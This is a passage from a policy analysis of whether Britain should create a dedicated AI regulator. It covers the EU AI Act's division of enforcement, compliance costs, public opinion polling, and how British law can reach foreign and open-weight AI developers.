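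Unlike the Ofcom merger, the committee's proposal would add a regulator and apparently leave the others in place. To copy the merger, Parliament would have to move all the AI work of the ICO, the EHRC and the rest into the new body. That would create worse boundaries than it removed. If a retailer's software unfairly rejected women applying for jobs and its manager then did the same at interview, the AI regulator would handle the software and the EHRC the manager. Television and telecoms companies were becoming one industry, but a hospital and a bank that both use AI still have little in common.

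Ministers could also cut the budget of a single AI regulator, as they did with the EHRC. The EHRC was formed in 2007 by merging three equality commissions, and it started with about £70 million a year, roughly four times what it has now.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act combines a central regulator with national ones. An AI Office within the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most AI products and the organisations that use them. Financial regulators normally keep responsibility for banks. Bodies that protect equality and other fundamental rights can obtain the records that the Act makes companies keep, and can ask for tests if the records are not enough.

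In the recruitment example, this would put the American model under a central office and the Leeds program under a product regulator. The EHRC could then see the vendor's test results without employing its own team of engineers. Its budget is £17.1 million a year, so the right to see those results might help it more than a modest budget increase.

There is little evidence yet of how well the EU's system works, so neither the committee's supporters nor its opponents can cite enforcement there to support their case. The AI Office has had the power to fine model developers only since August 2026. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and those for recruitment software will not apply until December 2027.

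EU governments have set up different kinds of national authorities to enforce the AI Act. Spain created a dedicated AI agency, while Ireland divided the work among existing regulators and planned a central office to coordinate them. Because both countries have to enforce the same law, comparing their results in a few years should be a much fairer test of the two approaches than debating hypothetical designs in Britain.

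### What a new body would cost

Ofcom took three years after the government's white paper to take up its powers, even though it inherited experienced staff and case files from its predecessors. Parliament passed a short Act so that Ofcom could start preparing before the main law was ready. It could do the same for an AI regulator, but a completely new body would have no predecessor to inherit staff from.

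Existing regulators do not necessarily move faster when they need a new law. Ministers published their white paper on online harms in April 2019, and Ofcom could not enforce the first main safety duties until March 2025. Most of that time was spent writing and passing the Online Safety Act and preparing the codes. Delay is therefore a good argument for increasing regulators' budgets now, but a weaker one for giving new powers to Ofcom rather than to another body.

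A new regulator would also be expensive to run. With 200 staff costing £90,000 each, it would need £18 million a year, slightly more than the EHRC's entire budget. It would also compete with Ofcom and the ICO for many of their staff. If 20 of Ofcom's 60 AI specialists moved to the new body, Ofcom would lose a third of its AI expertise, and the country as a whole would have no more than before.

AI may reduce some of these costs for everyone. The EHRC used supervised software to group more than 50,000 consultation responses by theme. Stephenson said the work would otherwise have taken several years or several hundred thousand pounds. Similar software could also help regulators sort complaints, although people would still have to investigate them.

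An AI regulator's remit would also overlap with those of existing regulators. Ofcom expects pornography sites to check their users' ages, and one method it accepts is software that estimates age from a picture of the user's face. The ICO already has an interest because the picture is personal data. An AI regulator might classify the software as high-risk because it uses biometric data, and require approval before anyone used it. A site could then be in breach of the Online Safety Act while it waited for approval. Parliament could avoid this by saying which regulator's decision came first, but it would have to do so for many overlaps.

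### Sorting failures by their cause

The dispute would be easier to settle if somebody recorded why each harmful system had escaped attention. Different causes call for different remedies:

| Why nobody stopped the harm | Possible example | Remedy most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| The law set no standard to enforce | Face searches on the police national database | A specific law, whoever enforces it |
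| A regulator had powers but too few staff | The EHRC and benefits software, on Stephenson's account | More money |
| A regulator had money but did too little | AI in finance, in the Treasury Committee's view | Outside pressure, perhaps from a central body |
| No regulator had the job of checking | Recruitment software | A coordinator that can assign the job, or a single regulator |
| An organisation dropped its own safeguards | HMRC's child benefit checks | Rules on notice and on changes after approval |

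The 13 regulators could log every complaint about AI for a year, recording whether they investigated it, passed it to another regulator or closed it as outside their remit, and how long this took. If no regulator took up 40% of complaints, or if that many spent months moving between regulators, the case for a single body would be strong. If this happened to only 2%, and most of the others were waiting for an investigator, the money for a new body should go to the existing regulators instead. The log would miss people who never learned that AI had affected them, so somebody would also have to inspect a random sample of AI systems.

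Ministers could test the regulators' main claim by restoring the EHRC's lost £9 million a year for two years, on condition that it spent the money on AI in recruitment and benefits. If journalists or campaigners still found faults before the EHRC did, lack of money would no longer be a convincing explanation.

The Commons technology committee has already asked for some of this information. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the committee recommended in 2024 that the next government report to it every quarter on how well the existing approach was working. Figures on complaints, delays and unfilled posts would make those reports useful, and the regulators could start collecting them without waiting for an Act.

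## Effects on growth and reach over foreign developers

New duties to test AI systems and seek approval for them would cost companies money, whichever body enforced them. The committee expects companies to recover some of that money if the rules are proportionate, because people are more willing to use technology they trust. Critics fear that companies would invest elsewhere, and doubt that Britain could make the American and Chinese developers that matter most comply. These objections partly conflict, since a company that could safely ignore British law would have no reason to avoid Britain because of it.

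The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. At the top of that range, the economy would be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The estimates concern AI in general and do not isolate the effect of regulation. But even a 1% change in that top figure, whether a loss from clumsy rules or a gain from greater trust, would amount to £4 billion, far more than the £18 million a year that a 200-person regulator might cost.

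### What people say and what they do

In its summary, the Joint Committee on Human Rights says that its plan need not compromise growth where AI can be used safely. It quotes a witness: "The only growth worth having is one that protects human rights." This is a value judgement, and someone who agreed with it could still expect the plan to slow growth. Lord Holmes went further in the Lords in June, calling the choice between regulation and innovation a falsehood that recurs "with tedious inevitability", according to Hansard.

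Surveys show that the public wants regulation. The best is probably the one described in NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, because it used a panel recruited by random sampling. NatCen surveyed 3,513 UK residents in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. According to National Technology News' *72% of UK public say new laws would ‘boost comfort’ with AI*, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful product.

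Later polls point the same way:

- The 89% support for an independent regulator that Holmes and Clement-Jones cite comes from Ada Lovelace polling in December 2025. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* confirms that the regulator in question would have enforcement powers.
- YouGov collected answers from 2,911 adults that month for Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*. A summary of the survey, Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, reports that 78% wanted AISI or a similar body to have real powers.
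- In an earlier YouGov poll, 74% supported making AISI a regulator and 71% supported licensing, according to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025).
- Four in five adults wanted mandatory testing for harms before release, as Figueiredo (2026), in *AI-specific regulation backed by four in five UK adults, survey shows*, reports. The Internet Watch Foundation, which campaigns against child sexual abuse material, commissioned that poll.

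Campaigners paid for some of these polls, but the results are too similar for the funding to explain them. A more serious problem is that people can want a strong regulator, cheap AI products and low taxes all at once, and a poll about the regulator will not show which of the others they would give up.

DSIT (2026), the government department then responsible for AI, surveyed 30,698 adults between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, although 74% worried that AI might give them inaccurate information. Most people answered online, which may make use look a little higher than it is. Even so, millions of people seem to use generative AI while wanting stricter rules for it.

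Distrust may still deter some people from using AI. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, reports a survey of 3,727 adults in mid-2025. The most common barrier to using AI was lack of trust in its content, named by 38%. But 56% of people who never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. This may be because people who trust AI are more likely to use it, or because using it builds trust. If the second effect is stronger, free training could increase adoption more than legislation would.

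Gilbert and Zandermann also distinguish AI that people choose to use from AI that other people use on them. A woman who distrusts a chatbot can close it, but if she distrusts a retailer's recruitment program, she can only decide not to apply, and the retailer may not notice. Public distrust therefore does little to slow the adoption of the systems that most concern the committee, and making them more trustworthy would not obviously speed it up. The reason to regulate them is that they can treat people unfairly.

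Parker (2025) argues in *Great (public) expectations* that making AI "safe before sale" would build public confidence and help organisations to deploy it. The best British evidence for a similar effect is Michael Birtwistle's account of police forces that held back from facial recognition because they were unsure what the law allowed. Similarly, an employer that cannot inspect a recruitment program might be more willing to buy one that a regulator had checked.

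### What rules cost companies

Firms that don't use AI mostly give reasons other than regulation. When the Office for National Statistics asked businesses about barriers to adopting AI in 2023, 39% had difficulty finding a use for it, 21% mentioned cost and 16% mentioned a lack of skills. But these firms were answering under Britain's light rules, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would react to heavier ones. Most were also potential buyers of AI, and the committee's plan would burden sellers more.

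The most detailed estimates of sellers' costs are forecasts from the European Commission's 2021 work on the AI Act, made before any company had tried to comply. The Commission expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of between 5% and 9% of the system's value. A company without a formal quality management system might have to spend another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

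The set-up cost is what would hurt the Leeds company in the recruitment example. If it spent £250,000, that would be £6,250 for each of its 40 customers, while a rival with 4,000 customers would spend only £62.50 on each. Baroness Stowell feared this kind of barrier to entry, though the regulator could lower it by giving small vendors free test data or a standard set of documents.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the AI Act, used similar figures to estimate that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's figures objected that the think tank had assumed companies had no existing safeguards and had applied the costs of high-risk systems far too widely. This matters for Britain because the committee's plan also leaves open how many AI products would count as high-risk. The total cost would be modest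 if a tenth of them did, but not if vague wording brought in half.

Some of the strongest evidence that rules can deter companies comes from data protection. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the GDPR, the EU law on which Britain's is based, led about a third of them to leave. The number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps were presumably little used or careless with people's data, but the effect on companies was still large and should worry supporters of an AI Bill. The GDPR applied to nearly every app that handled personal data, however harmless. The committee's lighter treatment of low-risk AI is meant to avoid that, but it would have to work in practice.

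An approval process does not always deter investors. Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February that Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software, had just raised $1.5 billion, the largest funding round in Europe so far that year. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a car to be authorised before anyone can use it as a self-driving car on British roads. But Wayve hopes to sell its software around the world, and its cars could hardly have operated legally without a law of this kind. Approval gives Wayve access to a new market, whereas the Leeds company is already selling its product and would have to stop until it was approved.

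### Why the EU postponed its duties

Opponents of a British AI Bill can point out that the EU has delayed the most demanding part of its AI Act. The Digital Omnibus moved the start of duties for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI inside products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts, it moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028.

The European Commission's main practical reason for proposing the delay in November 2025 was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires vendors to make their systems accurate and robust, and the standards are supposed to explain how to measure that. Without them, vendors would have had to guess how. Many governments had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission was under political pressure too, as more than 40 European chief executives, including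 those of Airbus and ASML, had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause because they thought the rules were unclear and bad for competitiveness.

The delay shows that a legislature can set deadlines too early for experts to finish writing the standards. Parliament could avoid this by having each duty start a fixed period, perhaps 12 months, after the regulator publishes the relevant code. That would also be fairer to companies that prepare early, some of which spent money in Europe to meet a date that was then postponed.

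The EU's high-risk duties have never applied, so ministers cannot use their delay as proof that regulation failed or damaged growth. The delay also does not show that the EU has given up on them. The EU's bans on certain uses have been in force since February 2025, and developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025.

British companies that sell in the EU will have to comply with the Act anyway. If the Leeds company had a customer in Dublin, it would need to test its program to European standards, and a British regulator that accepted the same tests would add very little to its costs. The committee wants to start from the EU's duties but tailor them to the UK, and each change would raise the cost of the British tests. From December 2027, researchers could compare British vendors that sell in Europe with similar ones that don't. If the first group launched fewer products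 or lost investment, ministers would have much better evidence than they have today.

### How British law reaches companies abroad

Parliament can regulate what foreign AI developers supply to people in Britain, as the Online Safety Act already does. The Act applies to a foreign service that has many users in the UK or targets them, and Ofcom can demand information from the company and fine it. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, firms based in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models and are outside the UK's jurisdiction. That is true only of what they do in their own laboratories.

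Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that regulating foreign companies works best with large ones, because they have a lot to lose in Britain. He pointed to the number of people they employ around King's Cross. Small offshore services are harder to reach, since they have no staff or offices in the country and less reason to care about access to it. Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block such services, but in February 2026 Breeze said that those powers were "yet to be tested".

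Fines alone can be weak against a foreign company, because one with no money in Britain can refuse to pay. The regulator must then try to collect the fine abroad or seek to have the company's service blocked in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that a British regulator had no authority over it.

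The ICO has had similar trouble with an AI developer. In May 2022 it fined Clearview AI, an American face-search company, about £7.5 million. Clearview argued that it was outside the ICO's jurisdiction because its customers were foreign police forces and government agencies, and a tribunal agreed in October 2023. A higher tribunal reversed that decision two years later. The ICO therefore needed more than three years to establish that the law applied to Clearview, which was not selling its service in Britain and had little to lose if it were shut out of the British market.

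AI agents may make jurisdiction even harder to establish. William Malcolm of the ICO told the committee that when agents make automated decisions, it can be hard to tell where in the supply chain a decision happens, or even whether it happens in the UK.

In many of the committee's examples, though, the regulator could more easily act against the company using the AI than against its developer. It could forbid a retailer to use a recruitment program that lacked approval. A retailer with shops in Britain could not ignore the order, and the program's American developer would have to supply the test results its customers needed or lose their business. This is a good reason to put duties on deployers as well as developers, even if developers are better placed to prevent the harm.

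### When a developer stays away

A foreign company can also respond to a rule by withholding its product. At the end of March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop using Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. Italy got these changes even though it has a smaller population than Britain.

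Users in the EU have waited longer than those in Britain for some products. Meta launched Threads, its rival to X, in Britain in July 2023 but not in the EU until December, and its executives cited uncertainty about forthcoming European rules. In summer 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models that handle both images and text in the EU. Britain may have gained from lighter rules in the Threads case, though a five-month wait for a social network is a small economic loss.

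How a company reacts probably depends on what the rule requires. If a British regulator asked only for test results, Meta could provide them cheaply. But Meta does not build separate models for different countries, so if the regulator demanded a differently trained model, Meta would have to change its product worldwide, add a filter to the British version or leave Britain out. Britain has about 3% of the world economy, so it is less able than the EU to insist on a worldwide change.

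The UK could improve its position with foreign developers by matching the requirements of larger markets. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that some platforms are acting on disinformation because of the EU's Digital Services Act, although Ofcom cannot require them to act on disinformation that is lawful. If they apply the same measures everywhere, British users get some of the protection without a British law. The committee wants governments to promote consistent standards, and Burnham's proposed compact might eventually provide some.

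Avoiding legislation does not guarantee access either. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from British customers in September 2026, when Britain had no AI Act. Sometimes regulation is working as intended when a product is withheld. Britain should not want an image generator whose developer would rather leave than show that it cannot digitally undress real people.

### Models that anyone can download

The threat of losing access to the British market is much weaker against a developer that gives its model away. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the low price of Chinese open-weight models to speed up their adoption, embedding foreign systems in the British economy. Once a British company has copied such a model onto its own computers, it no longer needs the developer, and the developer may earn nothing from Britain that a regulator could take away.

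The regulator could still control much of what businesses did with the model. If the Leeds company built its program on a Chinese model, it would need the same approval as before, and it could run the necessary tests on its own copy. In that respect, an open-weight model is easier to inspect than one that stays on an American company's computers. The regulator could also order websites to stop offering a dangerous model to British users, though some people would find other copies.

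The regulator could do very little about a man who makes sexual images of a colleague on his own laptop. He has no licence to lose, and he may have removed any safeguards the developer built in. The police could prosecute him if they found him, but only the developer could have stopped him in advance, by making the model safer or not publishing it. Similarly, the committee's proposed ban on very powerful AI could stop Google DeepMind from training such a system in London, but it would not keep one out of Britain if a laboratory in China published it.

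Uneven rules could make this worse. If products from American companies needed expensive approval and free Chinese models did not, businesses would have a reason to switch to the models that are hardest to control. The duty should therefore depend on what the system does and apply to whoever supplies or uses it in Britain, whether they paid for the underlying model or downloaded it for free.

### Pressure from Washington

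Lord Rook, a Labour member of the committee, asked Narayan in February about rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the United States was weakening its work with other countries. Narayan replied that the United States was a key ally and listed other governments he had recently met, including those of India, Australia and France. The exchange does not show whether American pressure has affected British legislation.

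In February 2025 the *Guardian* quoted unnamed Labour sources who said that ministers had delayed the AI bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. The government had other reasons to hesitate, including its hopes for investment and its difficulty in deciding what the bill should cover. Hersey (2025), in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*, reports that the technology minister effectively ruled out an overarching bill for the foreseeable future in December 2025, a day before the Ada Lovelace Institute published its 89% figure.

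Dropping the bill did not prevent friction with the United States. Later in December 2025 the United States suspended the technology deal, and press reports linked this to wider trade disputes, including one over Britain's tax on large digital companies. In September 2026 the White House had AISI's access to new models cut off for several weeks, although Britain again had no AI law to retaliate against.

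British ministers have also been willing to regulate American companies when they thought the harm serious enough. They have kept the Online Safety Act, Ofcom is investigating X, and the October amendment on cyber security may give ministers powers over foreign AI developers. Judging by those unnamed sources, American pressure probably helped delay the 2024 bill, but it does not explain why ministers have not yet regulated how British employers, police forces and government departments use AI.
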